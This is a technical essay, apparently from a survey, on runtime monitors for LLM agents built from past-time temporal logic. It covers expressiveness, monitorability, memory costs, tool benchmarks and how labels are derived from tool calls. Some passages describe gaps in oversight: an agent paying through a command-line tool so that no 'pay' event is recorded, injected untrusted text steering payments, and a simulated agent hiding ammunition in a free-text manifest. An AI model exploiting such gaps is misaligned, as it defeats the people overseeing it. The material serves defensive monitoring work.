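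Bounded past formulas define exactly the definite languages. Li and Cotterell (2026) prove this in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* for formulas whose only temporal operator is "previous". Adding windowed operators doesn't extend what the formulas can define, because each one abbreviates a formula built from "previous". For instance, O≤2 A is short for A ∨ Y A ∨ Y Y A. Conversely, a designer could express any definite language by listing the acceptable windows. The payments agent has five propositions (approve, pay, receipt, revoke and untrusted), which allow 32 kinds of event. A rule with horizon 3 therefore divides 32⁴, or 1,048,576, possible four-event windows into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

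The "previous" operator is worth keeping even in a library that offers windows. Li and Cotterell show that, for any fixed k greater than 1, an operator that checks whether A held at one of the previous k events defines strictly fewer languages than "previous" does. A library that offers only "within the last three steps" therefore cannot express some bounded rules.

R2, the standing permission, is not a bounded rule. For any horizon h, one trace can consist of an approval, h idle events and a payment, and another of a revocation, h idle events and a payment. Their last h + 1 events match, so every formula with horizon h gives both payments the same verdict, but R2 accepts the first payment and rejects the second. *Expressiveness of Extended Bounded Response LTL* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar argument for rules of the form "whenever p, q has held at every event so far".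 "Pay only if the agent has never read untrusted text" is such a rule.

An unwindowed "once" would not be enough for R2 either. By Li and Cotterell's test, "once" and "previous" together cannot express a rule if its smallest automaton has two states where events can lead from each to the other and some sequence of events leaves both unchanged. A standing permission has two such states, "approved" and "not approved". Approvals and revocations lead from one to the other, and an idle event changes neither. A rule language without "since" therefore cannot express a permission that people can revoke and renew, even if it has unwindowed "once" and "historically".

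Past-time LTL with "since" defines exactly the star-free languages, as Cimatti and colleagues recall from earlier work. These languages can be built from single events using concatenation, union and complement, without an operator for unlimited repetition. *Syntactic Complexity of Finite/Cofinite, Definite, and Reverse Definite Languages* (2012) places definite languages near the bottom of the standard ranking of star-free languages by complexity. It also covers their mirror image, reverse definite languages, in which membership depends only on a fixed number of opening events. "The run began with a login" is an example, and no bounded past formula can check it late in a run.

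Even with a bounded rule, a monitor that reports on the whole run must keep a record of whether the rule has ever failed. R1 has horizon 3, but "R1 has failed at some point" is O ¬R1, which has no finite horizon. By event 20, the last four events may contain no sign of the violation at event 6, so the monitor has to store the alarm when it occurs.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

A verdict on the whole run must also account for events that have not happened yet. Bauer and colleagues therefore classify finite traces by their possible continuations. A finite trace is a good prefix for a rule if every infinite continuation satisfies the rule, and a bad prefix if every infinite continuation violates it. The monitor reports "satisfied" on good prefixes, "violated" on bad ones and "undecided" on all others. An ugly prefix is an undecided trace that no further events can turn into a good or bad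 one, so the monitor can stop when it reaches one.

Bauer and colleagues, following Pnueli and Zaks (2006), call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. The table applies this definition to five rules for an agent that can always make another payment.

| Rule | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R1 | no | yes, at an unapproved payment | yes |
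| The agent eventually logs out | yes, at the logout | no | yes |
| No payment until a login, and a login occurs | yes, at the login | yes, at an earlier payment | yes |
| Every payment eventually gets a receipt | no | no | no |
| Every payment gets a receipt within two steps | no | yes, when the deadline passes | yes |

Every rule of the form "always A", where A is a past formula, is monitorable because no finite trace is ugly. If some continuation of a trace breaks the rule, A is false at some event of that continuation. The value of A at that event depends only on events up to it, so later events cannot undo the violation, and the trace has an extension that is a bad prefix. If no continuation breaks the rule, the trace is already a good prefix.

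Past-time LTL is enough to write A for every safety property that LTL can express, by a theorem that Cimatti and colleagues credit to Chang and colleagues. Putting a rule into this form can make it harder to read, however. Suppose that logging must stay on until an audit has started and a manager has then signed it off. With the forward-looking operator "release" (R), the rule is audit R (signoff R logging). The equivalent backward-looking rule, adapted from an example by Cimatti and colleagues, is

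always (H logging ∨ O(signoff ∧ O audit ∧ H logging)).

"Every payment eventually gets a receipt" is a liveness property, so no finite trace can violate it. No finite trace can prove that it holds either, because the agent could always make another payment and never receive a receipt. Every finite trace is therefore ugly, and the monitor reports "undecided" from the first event onwards.

Monitorability is a fairly weak guarantee, because it means only that a final verdict remains possible. Bauer and colleagues give the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, where U is "until" and G is "always". Suppose p means read-only mode, q means draft mode and r means a manager's sign-off. An agent that stays in read-only mode forever satisfies this rule, while one that stays in draft mode forever violates it. The monitor reports "undecided" forever in both cases, although the rule is monitorable. With a safety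 property, by contrast, a run that never triggers an alarm has satisfied the rule.

Papers also define "monitorable" differently. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues) at one point describes it as requiring every infinite trace to have a finite prefix that settles the formula. On that wording, "always R1" would not be monitorable, because a run that keeps R1 forever never reaches a final verdict.

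Some tools also report violations later than necessary, because they wait until the trace contains a complete derivation of the violation from the formula as written. Bauer and colleagues compare G p with G(p ∨ X false) and G(p ∨ F false), where X is "next" and F is "eventually". "False" never holds, so all three formulas mean "always p". When p fails, such a tool reports it immediately for G p, one event later for G(p ∨ X false), and never for G(p ∨ F false). Bauer and colleagues' construction depends on the formula's meaning instead, so it reports at the earliest possible event for all three. A team that generates formulas automatically should test its tool for this problem, because generated formulas often contain redundant parts.

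### How many ordinary rules are unmonitorable

Bauer and colleagues tested their construction on a collection of specifications that Dwyer and colleagues had gathered from real projects in the 1990s. Of its 447 specifications, 108 carried the label LTL, and 97 of those were usable. For 43 of the 97, or 44%, the resulting monitor had a single state that always reported "undecided". (Another passage of the paper gives 44 formulas, but only 43 is consistent with the 54 monitorable ones it reports.)

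This percentage does not carry over to policies for agents, because most of the specifications described concurrent and reactive systems, and people often wrote them for model checkers, which handle "eventually" without difficulty. But the result does show that a formula can be correct and useful for verification before deployment, yet worthless in a monitor. Generating the monitor and checking whether it can ever reach a verdict other than "undecided" would reveal the problem before anyone relies on the monitor.

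Mascle and colleagues found that all the formulas become monitorable under a graded semantics, which has several levels of violation. For the rule "the drone is always stable", the four grades are that the drone is stable at every event, at all but finitely many events, at infinitely many events, and at least once. If the drone is unstable at take-off and then stable for a moment, the strictest grade is false and the weakest is true. The two middle grades are still undecided, because no finite trace can settle them.

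Graded verdicts are useful for the drone, since a shaky take-off is less serious than a flight that never becomes stable. They help much less with requests and answers. The weakest grade of "every request is eventually answered" requires only that at least one event either has no request or has one that is eventually answered. The first event without a request makes this true. The formula then counts as monitorable, but its verdict does not show whether anyone answers requests.

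### Adding a deadline

The usual remedy is to replace "eventually" with a deadline, which produces a safety property, as in R4. As a condition on the past, "every request gets an answer within k steps" becomes

always ¬(Yᵏ request ∧ H≤k ¬answer),

where Yᵏ stands for k nested "previous" operators. In words, there is never a request exactly k steps ago with no answer from then until now. The formula has horizon k. It causes no false alarms at the start of a run, since Yᵏ request is false when fewer than k earlier events exist.

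For R4 with k = 2, the condition is ¬(Y Y pay ∧ H≤2 ¬receipt). It is true at event 5, when the receipt for the payment at event 3 arrives. It is false at event 8 because the agent paid at event 6 and no receipt has come since. The earlier past version of R4, ¬(¬receipt S≥2 pay), also turns false at event 8 but stays false until a receipt arrives. The bounded version suits a log because it raises one alarm for each missed deadline. The earlier version suits a display of payments that still lack receipts.

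Adding a deadline of k steps to "eventually" changes the requirement. With k = 2, a receipt three steps after the payment is a violation, although it would satisfy "eventually". No value of k makes the two rules equivalent, so the policy's owner has to decide how long a receipt may take. A longer deadline causes fewer alarms about slow receipts but delays the alarm about a missing one, since the violation becomes final only k steps after the payment. If the agent stops producing events, a deadline counted in steps never passes.

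The event that triggers the rule also matters. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) simulates an agent that plans medical evacuations under an order to evacuate urgent casualties within an hour. The paper's formula for this order applies when an aircraft launches, and requires a casualty report from within the previous hour. An agent that never launches an aircraft therefore satisfies the formula. A monitor that blocks violations would also refuse a launch 70 minutes after the only report, which is surely not the purpose of the order. The past form above avoids both problems because its alarm depends on how long a request has gone unanswered.

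A guarantee that every error will eventually be detected can be of little use without a deadline. Bollig describes a system in which an observer cannot record an error directly but always later receives a signal that reveals it. That signal may take any finite number of steps to arrive, so the delay has no upper limit. A wrong payment that shows up only when the supplier complains is a similar case.

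If nobody can name a deadline, a monitor can estimate one from the run. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) compares how long an open request has waited with how long earlier requests waited for their answers. The verdict is "presumably violated" if the open request has already waited longer than all of them, and "presumably satisfied" otherwise. Both verdicts are predictions that later events can refute. After one very slow answer early in the run, the monitor will also give "presumably satisfied" for any later request until it has waited longer than that.

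### Counting in twos

Even unwindowed past-time LTL cannot express that an event has occurred an odd number of times so far. Suppose a smart-home agent operates a lamp with a button that turns it on if it is off, and off if it is on. The lamp starts off, and the log records each press only as "toggle". The lamp is on exactly when the number of toggles is odd, so no past-time LTL formula over this log can express "the lamp is on".

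On a trace in which every event is a toggle, the value of every past-time formula eventually stops changing. This is clear for propositions, and it carries over to negations, conjunctions and Y A. Once the values of A and B have both settled, A S B is true from then on if B is true, and false from then on if both are false. If A is true and B is false, A S B keeps its previous value. Its value therefore settles in every case. "An odd number of toggles" alternates between true and false forever, so no past-time formula can express it.

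This is a limit of the logic, not of monitors in general, since a program can track whether the number is odd with a single bit. Ordinary code can do the counting and pass the result to the formula as a proposition, as with the counters in Xiao and colleagues' system. Logging "switched on" and "switched off" as different events also solves the problem, because the lamp is then on exactly when ¬off S on is true.

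### Requirements on several runs

A temporal formula is true or false of a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for a requirement on a set of runs. An important example is the requirement that untrusted text must not influence which supplier the agent pays.

No rule about single runs can express this requirement. An agent that always pays supplier A, whatever its emails contain, satisfies the requirement, and so does an agent that always pays supplier B. The rule would therefore have to accept a run with a harmless email and a payment to A, and a run with a malicious email and a payment to B. But then it would also accept both runs of an agent that pays A after the harmless email and B after the malicious one, which violates the requirement because the email determines the payment. R3 is a cruder substitute that forbids payments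 soon after untrusted text, whether or not the text influenced them.

Secrecy requirements are similar. In one of Bollig's examples, a secret event leaves the observer's record unchanged, so the observer can never infer that it happened. Whether a run reveals the secret depends on which other runs would have produced the same record. Bollig treats this as a question for model checking, which needs a model of the system that a monitor attached to a black-box agent doesn't have.

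A bounded rule also cannot express probabilities over runs. Suppose that at most one run in a thousand may contain an unapproved payment. A rule that rejects every run with such a payment requires a rate of zero, while a rule that accepts these runs would accept every run of an agent that makes an unapproved payment each time. A monitor can classify each run, but estimating the rate requires a sample of runs and a statistical method. Testing for influence also requires both when a language model chooses its output at random, because two runs with the same inputs may differ by chance. The test has to compare how often each payment occurs.

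### Chains of relations and the meaning of text

MFOTL, which adds variables for data, still cannot follow chains of unlimited length. Suppose that a company may not pay any firm that a sanctioned person owns, directly or through other firms. A formula can check ownership only up to a fixed number of links, so an owner can evade the check by using a longer chain.

Kekatos and colleagues simulate data moving between computers, where a confidential record must have no route through open channels to a forbidden computer. They sketch a proof that no single MFOTL formula expresses this requirement correctly for networks of every size. First-order logic cannot define reachability in general, and temporal operators only add the ability to refer to other times. The result does not cover logics with recursion, which can express reachability.

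If a network is small and fixed, a designer could list every route, but the list would become wrong if the agent opened a new channel. A formula that takes the current channels as input can handle such changes if the number of computers has a known maximum. Kekatos and colleagues instead use a separate component that searches the current network for routes. They acknowledge that for networks with a known maximum size, the choice between the two is a matter of engineering. The component seems simpler to maintain than a formula listing every possible route.

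A temporal-logic formula also cannot interpret text, so another program has to supply propositions about what the text means. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' scenarios, an agent changes the manifest of a medical flight. The cargo field still says "cargo", and only the free-text description mentions ammunition. A formula can forbid the flight from crossing the front line with weapons on board, but another component has to recognise the ammunition. In their experiments, that component searched for words from a fixed list and had no measured error rate. Whether the crossing counts as treachery under the laws of war also depends on intent, which they say a monitor cannot establish.

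The framework marks verdicts that rest on this word search as "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated". Here "presumably" means only that the word search may have been wrong, because all the rules concern the past or the current state and later events never change a verdict. Operators should read "presumably" differently in the counting semantics for requests and answers, where it means that later events may prove the verdict wrong.

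### Data, arithmetic and bounded lookback

Limiting how far values can depend on the past can make a monitoring problem solvable. Checking a past formula on the events so far is easy even when the events contain numbers, because the monitor only has to compare recorded values. Reporting a violation as soon as it becomes unavoidable is much harder, because the monitor has to determine whether any continuation could still satisfy the rule.

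*Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that buys concert tickets. One rule requires the agent to always keep the cheapest suitable ticket offered so far, and another requires it to end up with a particular 100-euro ticket. Once the agent holds a cheaper ticket, it can no longer satisfy both rules. A monitor that considers possible continuations of the run can report this immediately, while one that checks only the events so far may have to wait until the run ends.

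Gianola and colleagues note that the harder problem is undecidable even with simple arithmetic, so no algorithm solves it for every formula. The problem is undecidable because formulas can link each value to the one before it. A formula can require that a counter equal its previous value plus one, and can test whether it is zero. With a few such counters, a formula can describe the steps of any computer program. Determining whether some continuation satisfies the formula would then mean determining whether the program ever halts.

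Bounded lookback excludes such chains by requiring that the value at any event depend, through successive comparisons, on values from only a fixed number of earlier events. A monitor can then summarise all the possible situations in a finite number of cases. Other conditions also work. Gianola and colleagues identify decidable classes of rules that combine arithmetic with references to a database, including rules like those for the ticket buyer. They also built a prototype but have done only a preliminary evaluation of it.

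A rule with a short horizon can still have unbounded lookback. The rule "the balance always equals the previous balance minus the payment" has horizon 1, because each check involves only two neighbouring events. But each balance depends on the one before it, so the current balance depends on every payment since the start of the run.

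## Building the monitor and counting its cost

A monitor for a past-time formula can process each new event without rereading the earlier ones, just as a program can keep an account's balance current by updating one stored number at each payment. Havelund and Roşu showed how to generate such a monitor automatically from a formula. Their method works because the value of each operator depends only on the current event and one value stored at the previous event.

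| Operator | Value at the current event | Stored value before the first event |
|---|---|---|
| Y A | the stored value of A | false |
| O A | A is true now, or the stored value of O A is true | false |
| H A | A is true now, and the stored value of H A is true | true |
| A S B | B is true now, or A is true now and the stored value of A S B is true | false |

At each event, the monitor evaluates the innermost subformulas first and works outward. For R2, pay → (¬revoke S approve), it reads the propositions, then evaluates the since-clause, then the implication. Between events it stores only the since-clause's truth value, which takes one bit.

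| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | approve | idle | pay | untrusted text read | receipt | pay | revoke | pay |
| Stored bit before the event | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬revoke S approve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | true | true | true | true | true | true | true | false |

The running time is proportional to the length of the trace times the size of the formula, and the memory stays the same however long the run lasts. Havelund and Roşu's example has nine subformulas. Storing the current and previous value of each would take 18 bits, but the calculation uses only three of the previous values, one for each temporal operator.

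Two mistakes are easy to make when writing this code by hand. One is to overwrite a stored value too early. The rule pay → Y(¬pay S approve) allows one payment per approval, and its since-clause becomes false at the payment itself. If the program replaces the stored value before evaluating "previous", it reads the new value and rejects the payment even if an approval came just before it. The other is to skip events that are not payments because R2 is true of them anyway. The monitor would then miss the approval at event 1 and reject the payment at event 3.

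Havelund and Roşu expect evaluating the propositions to take most of the time, since the logic itself needs only a few machine instructions. They look for an order of evaluation that lets the monitor skip some propositions. In R2, for example, the monitor doesn't need to check whether an approval event is also a revocation. Skipping evaluations would matter more for an agent if recognising untrusted text required a call to another model.

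### Adding a window

A windowed operator depends on how long ago something happened, so one bit is not enough. For A S≤k B, the monitor can store an age and update it at each event:

- If B is true, the age becomes 0.
- If B is false and A is true, the age increases by 1.
- If both are false, the age becomes infinite.

The age starts at infinity, and A S≤k B is true when the age is at most k. The monitor only needs to track the latest B, because an earlier B has a greater age and requires A to have held for longer.

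In R1, pay → O≤3 approve, the operator "once" is the same as "true since", so only a new approval resets the age.

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | approve | idle | pay | untrusted text read | receipt | pay | revoke | pay |
| Age of the approval | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| O≤3 approve | true | true | true | true | false | false | false | false |
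| R1 | true | true | true | true | true | false | true | false |

All ages above 3 have the same effect, so the monitor can stop counting at 4 and let 4 mean "too old or never". For a bound of k, the counter needs k + 2 values, which take about log₂(k) bits.

The same code handles "historically" by tracking the latest event at which the condition was false. For R3, the age of the untrusted text is 2 at event 6 and 4 at event 8. With a window of 3, the payment at event 6 fails and the payment at event 8 passes.

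### Why forgetting can take more memory

The table shows how much a monitor has to store for one operator or count, not including the memory for its subformulas.

| What the monitor has to know | Memory | With k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A has ever been true, or always been true, or true since B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same within a window of k steps reaching back from now | about log₂(k) bits | 10 bits |
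| Whether A was true exactly k steps ago | k bits | 1,000 bits |
| Whether this is more than the nth payment in the window | n ages of about log₂(k) bits | 50 bits for n = 5 |
| The exact number of payments in the window | k bits | 1,000 bits |

A rule can therefore need more memory if its approvals expire. O approve, under which an approval never expires, needs one bit. If approvals expire after 1,000 steps, the monitor needs ten bits, because it has to count the steps since the last approval. The horizon is a poor guide to memory, since O approve needs less despite having no finite horizon.

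Checking what happened "exactly 1,000 steps ago" takes much more memory, because each of the last 1,000 events will at some point be exactly 1,000 steps old. A monitor with fewer than 1,000 bits would end up in the same state after at least two different histories. When the first difference between those histories became 1,000 steps old, the monitor would give the same answer for both, which would be wrong for one of them. Thati and Roşu (2003), in *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications*, prove a similar lower bound for a formula that looks exactly n steps ahead.

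This affects the choice between the two backward-looking versions of R4, the receipt rule. The version that raises one alarm per missed deadline must track every payment that has no receipt yet, which takes k bits. The version that stays false until a receipt arrives needs only the age of the oldest such payment, which takes ten bits for a deadline of 1,000 steps. On an ordinary computer the difference rarely matters, since 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes. It could matter in a small embedded device, or if a monitor kept separate records for millions of customers.

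### Windows in clock time

For a clock-time window that reaches back from the present, the monitor can store a timestamp instead of an age. To check O[0,24h] approve, it needs to store only the time of the latest approval.

A window that ends some time before the present is harder to monitor. Suppose a transfer needs a request at least 30 minutes and at most two hours old. The agent makes requests at 9:00 and 9:50 and tries to make the transfer at 10:00. The request at 9:50 is too recent, but the one at 9:00 satisfies the rule, so the monitor must still have that request's timestamp. A simple monitor keeps a queue of the timestamps of all requests from the last two hours. At one request per second, the queue holds about 7,200 timestamps.

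In *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks*, Ulus avoids most of this storage by marking when in the future the condition will be true. For the request at 9:00, the monitor marks 9:30 to 11:00, and for the one at 9:50, it marks 10:20 to 11:50. These periods overlap, so the monitor merges them into one, from 9:30 to 11:50. For this rule, the monitor never has to store more than two separate periods, however often requests arrive.

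Merging doesn't help when the window is a single moment, such as "exactly 30 minutes ago", because the marked times don't overlap. It also doesn't help with sums. A limit on total spending over 30 days requires storing the time and amount of each payment in that period, so memory use depends on how often the agent pays.

### Rules with data

In a rule with variables, a subformula may be true for one payee and false for another. MonPoly therefore gives each subformula a table of the values that make it true. Consider its rule for unapproved payments:

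pay(p,a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24h] approve(p,a))

Suppose a manager approves 40 euros for a supplier called Acme at 9:00, and the agent pays Acme 9,000 euros at 10:00. The approval table contains (Acme, 40), and the payment table contains (Acme, 9,000). MonPoly removes from the payment table any row that also appears in the approval table. The row (Acme, 9,000) remains, so MonPoly reports it as a violation.

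These tables grow with the number of different values. The approval table has a row for each combination of payee and amount approved in the last 24 hours. Without a window, MonPoly would have to keep those rows until the end of the run. So although a bounded window takes a few extra bits in a rule without data, it can save a great deal of memory in a rule with data. Basin and colleagues report that MonPoly's worst-case memory use is polynomial in the size of the trace so far, which means it has no fixed limit on a long run.

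How a formula is written also affects the size of the tables. Basin and colleagues recommend (EXISTS x. p(x,y)) AND q(z) over the equivalent EXISTS x. (p(x,y) AND q(z)). Suppose p has 1,000 rows with ten different values of y, and q has 1,000 rows. The recommended version reduces p to ten rows before combining it with q, which gives 10,000 rows. The other version first builds a table with a million rows.

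MonPoly can still handle very large logs if a team splits them into slices and runs it on each one. In a case study with Google, Basin and colleagues checked more than 26 billion events from a two-year period this way. They checked stored logs offline, and in 2017 they were still working on a parallel version for live monitoring.

DejaVu, by Havelund, Peled and Ulus, also handles rules with data but accepts only past operators. It represents sets of values as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that can store large sets compactly.

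Tool calls often arrive as JSON, a text format with nested, labelled fields, but the original MonPoly accepts only flat lists of values. Lima Graf, Krstić and Schneider, in *Metric First-order Temporal Logic with Complex Data Types*, extended MonPoly to read JSON directly. In an earlier project they had used a separate conversion program, but found that keeping it consistent with the formulas by hand was error-prone, because a change to the event format could require changes to both.

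### Rules that look ahead

MonPoly accepts forward-looking operators with bounded windows, but it delays each verdict until it has read all the events that could affect that verdict. If every payment needs a receipt within 24 hours, MonPoly must store a day's worth of payments and receipts while it waits.

Ulus leaves out forward-looking operators because, he argues, tracking all possible futures can take exponential resources, and waiting for the answer makes it too late to act on. This is a good reason to write preconditions for payments with past operators. The argument is weaker for receipts, since the backward-looking versions of R4 raise the alarm no earlier than the forward-looking rule.

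### Automata, rewriting, networks and streams

With an automaton, most of the computation happens before the run begins. Bollig uses Moore machines, in which each event moves the monitor to a new state and each state has a fixed output. R2 needs three states: "approved", "not approved" and "just paid without approval". Only the last has the output "violated". The automaton then needs one table lookup per event, and its designer can search it in advance for states from which a violation is no longer possible. However, automata can become very large. A formula that combines ten conditions like the one in R1, each with its own kind of approval and k = 100, needs 70 stored bits, while the corresponding automaton could need about 10²⁰ states.

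Formula progression, a form of rewriting, replaces the formula after each event with whatever remains to be satisfied. Under R4, the payment at event 6 needs a receipt by event 8, so after event 6 the remaining requirement is a receipt at event 7 or 8. If no receipt arrives, the requirement becomes a receipt at event 8 after event 7, and false after event 8. Roşu and Havelund use rewriting for future-time LTL in *Rewriting-based Techniques for Runtime Verification*, and Thati and Roşu extend the approach to formulas with time windows and both past and future operators. The remaining formula can grow quickly. Thati and Roşu's algorithm needs memory of order m·2^m, where m is at most the length of the formula plus the sum of its time constants. With only past operators, it needs memory of order m. They also prove that some future-time formulas need exponential memory with any algorithm. *Efficient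 monitoring of safety properties*, a later paper by Havelund and Roşu, gives two algorithms for past-time formulas, one that uses rewriting and one that generates code.

A sequential network resembles an electronic circuit with one node for each subformula. Each node updates its stored value and passes its output to the node above, much as in Havelund and Roşu's monitor. To combine two formulas, a designer connects their networks and adds a node, so the sizes add rather than multiply. If every node stores a single true-or-false value, these networks recognise the same languages as finite automata. Ulus's monitors handle windows by also allowing nodes to store sets of times. Reinbacher, Függer and Brauer (2013), in *Runtime verification of embedded real-time systems*, designed hardware blocks for past operators with time windows. Their *Real-Time Runtime Verification on Chip* reports that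 the time to evaluate a windowed "since" is double logarithmic in the current time and the window's bounds. For a time near 2⁶⁴, the double logarithm is only 6. Such hardware could help in robots and vehicles, where a monitor must not slow down the controller.

Stream languages such as Lola describe a monitor with equations between sequences of values. R2's since-clause becomes an equation that makes "permitted" true if there is an approval now, or if there is no revocation now and "permitted" was true at the previous step. The same notation can define a running total or record whether a lamp has been toggled an odd number of times, which past-time LTL cannot express. But a reviewer has to read something closer to a program than to a policy. Lola also requires every input to supply a value at every step, which is inconvenient for events that arrive at irregular times. Later stream languages,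 such as TeSSLa, work with timestamped events.

### How fast the tools are

Ulus compared his own tool, Reelay, with MonPoly and another monitor, Aerial. The paper first appeared in 2019, but the version with the timings below cites work from 2023. The timings are total seconds for a million events on a 3.8 GHz Intel Xeon processor.

| Rule | Window in steps | Aerial | MonPoly | Reelay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
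| p since q | 1 to 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| p since q | 1 to 600 | 401.8 | 36.8 | 0.37 |
| q exactly b steps ago | b = 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| q exactly b steps ago | b = 600 | 294.0 | 15.3 | 10.5 |

Aerial slows down with longer windows because it expands them into individual steps. MonPoly slows down on "p since q" because it stores each occurrence of q in the window, and Ulus chose a trace in which q is frequent. Reelay merges the marked periods, so a longer window does not slow it down. But Ulus designed the "exactly b steps ago" test as a hard case for Reelay, his own method, because the marked times cannot merge.

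On 30 test cases that were more typical, also with a million events each, Reelay took 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, MonPoly 4.8 to 9.6 and Aerial 2.9 to 363. The comparison somewhat understates MonPoly's value, because none of the rules used variables for data. Ulus attributes part of Reelay's advantage to its being written in C++, while the other two tools are written in OCaml.

Even Aerial's slowest result is about 0.4 milliseconds per event, far less than a language model usually takes to write a tool call. A team monitoring a language-model agent can therefore choose a monitoring tool mainly for the rules it can express. Speed matters more for a controller that reads sensors thousands of times per second, because a monitor that takes 0.4 milliseconds per event would fall behind above about 2,500 events per second.

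### What a verified monitor certifies

Monitoring tools can contain errors. Schneider, Basin and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, proved a monitoring algorithm correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and generated a working monitor, VeriMon, from the formal description. On random inputs, they found discrepancies between its output and that of MonPoly and DejaVu. *Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider and Traytel, 2019) reports that the comparison revealed several errors in the unverified tools. These were corner cases, so they may seldom affect ordinary rules, but a team would have been unlikely to notice them by reading alarms.

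The first version of VeriMon used a simplified form of MonPoly's algorithm. It accepted fewer formulas than MonPoly and lacked many of the optimisations needed for competitive speed. *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic* presents a successor, VeriMon+, that can express everything MonPoly can, including sums and other aggregations.

Another approach is to verify the answers instead of the monitor. WhyMon, an unverified monitor, outputs a proof with each verdict. *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Herasimau, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified program that checks these proofs. Developers can then optimise WhyMon freely, because the checker rejects any proof that does not support the verdict. The checker cannot help if WhyMon crashes without giving a verdict.

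Both approaches guarantee that the verdict is correct for the given formula and trace, assuming that the compiler and other unverified software work properly. They do not guarantee that the formula expresses the company's policy or that the trace records what the agent did.

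## Getting from model behaviour to reliable propositions

A monitor that has been proved correct can still give a wrong verdict if a label is wrong. The proof covers how the monitor handles labels, such as "this event is an approval", but not the step that produces them.

A bounded rule limits how many labels can affect its verdict at any one event. R1 depends on five labels, one showing whether the current event is a payment and four showing whether each of the last four events is an approval. If each label is wrong 1% of the time, one or more of the five will be wrong at most 5% of the time, whether or not the errors are independent. R2 has no such limit, because its since-clause may depend on labels as far back as the start of the run.

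The labels may depend on much older events. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines a labelling function that takes all the inputs and outputs so far and returns the propositions that are now true. In the simplest case, it needs only the latest input and output. But "yes, go ahead" counts as an approval only if someone asked for one, perhaps twenty messages earlier. R1's horizon is 3 when measured in labels, but in such a case its verdict depends on a much longer stretch of raw text.

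The table lists common sources of labels, roughly from most to least reliable.

| Source | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | The agent called "pay" with payee Acme and amount 40 | The agent pays through a tool that the labelling program doesn't cover |
| Tool result | The bank accepted the payment | The tool reports success too early, or returns text that an outsider wrote |
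| Sensor threshold | The nearest person is at least 2 m away | Noise near the threshold, or a faulty sensor |
| Learned classifier | This message approves the payment | The classifier misreads the wording |

There are exceptions to this order. A well-calibrated thermometer is better evidence than the result of a web search.

### Tool calls and their results

The software around an agent has to read a tool call to execute it, so labelling the call takes no further interpretation. Kekatos and colleagues record events on a trusted path between the agent's planner and the program that executes its calls, which keeps the record of calls accurate even if an attacker takes over the planner. However, the record is only as complete as the set of tools it covers. For example, an agent with a general command-line tool could pay through the bank's website without producing any event labelled "pay".

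One call can make several propositions true at once. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulation, a call may both open a channel and give a record a new location. They put all these facts at a single time point, because listing them one after another would silently distort the windows. If every call produced three separate events, the four events in O≤3 would cover little more than one call.

A label can also describe where an argument came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add such labels to plans from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind defence against malicious instructions hidden in text. In CaMeL, one language model writes the plan as a short program without reading untrusted text. A second model reads that text but cannot call tools. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs, but a run-time monitor could use the same labels. They distinguish four origins, from most to least trusted:

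1. fixed text in the plan
2. the user's request
3. output from outside tools
4. output from the second model

A value computed from several others takes the least trusted of their origins. Suppose a plan reads a chat channel, has the second model extract Bob's email address and sends a message to that address. The address gets the least trusted label, so a rule that requires a trusted recipient rejects the plan, even if the address is correct. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that this cautious labelling blocks some safe plans.

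Labels of origin would allow a more precise rule than R3, which forbids any payment soon after untrusted text. A company could forbid only payments whose payee came from such text. This works in CaMeL because the planning model never reads untrusted text. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything, so any output after an untrusted message may depend on that message. The same cautious labelling would then mark every payment after the first such message as untrusted.

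Tool results need more care than tool calls, because their reliability depends on the tool. A record from the company's approval system is good evidence of an approval, but an email containing the words "approved by finance" shows only that someone wrote them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore trust the output of some tools but not others.

The rules and the labelling program must also use the same names. Nikolaou and colleagues gave four language models a fixed vocabulary and asked them to write formulas for 97 agent tasks. GPT-4.1 nano used names outside the vocabulary in 419 of its 655 formulas, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one of its 494. If the monitor treats unknown names as false, misspelling the name for approval in R1 makes the rule reject every payment, and misspelling "untrusted" in R3 makes that rule accept every payment. The monitor should refuse to load a formula that contains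 an unknown name.

### Messages that need interpretation

Rules about conversations need a program that interprets what people and models write. In *Temporal guardrails for LLM conversations*, a paper in the proceedings *AI Verification* (2026), Cohen and colleagues introduced a system for such rules called TemporalGuard. Nikolaou and colleagues describe it as enforcing past-time formulas over the conversation up to the current point. With formulas of this kind, a bank could allow its assistant to discuss an account only if the customer has verified their identity and not logged out since:

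discuss → (¬logout S verified).

The formula is simple, but a program has to decide whether each message discusses the account, completes the verification or ends the session.

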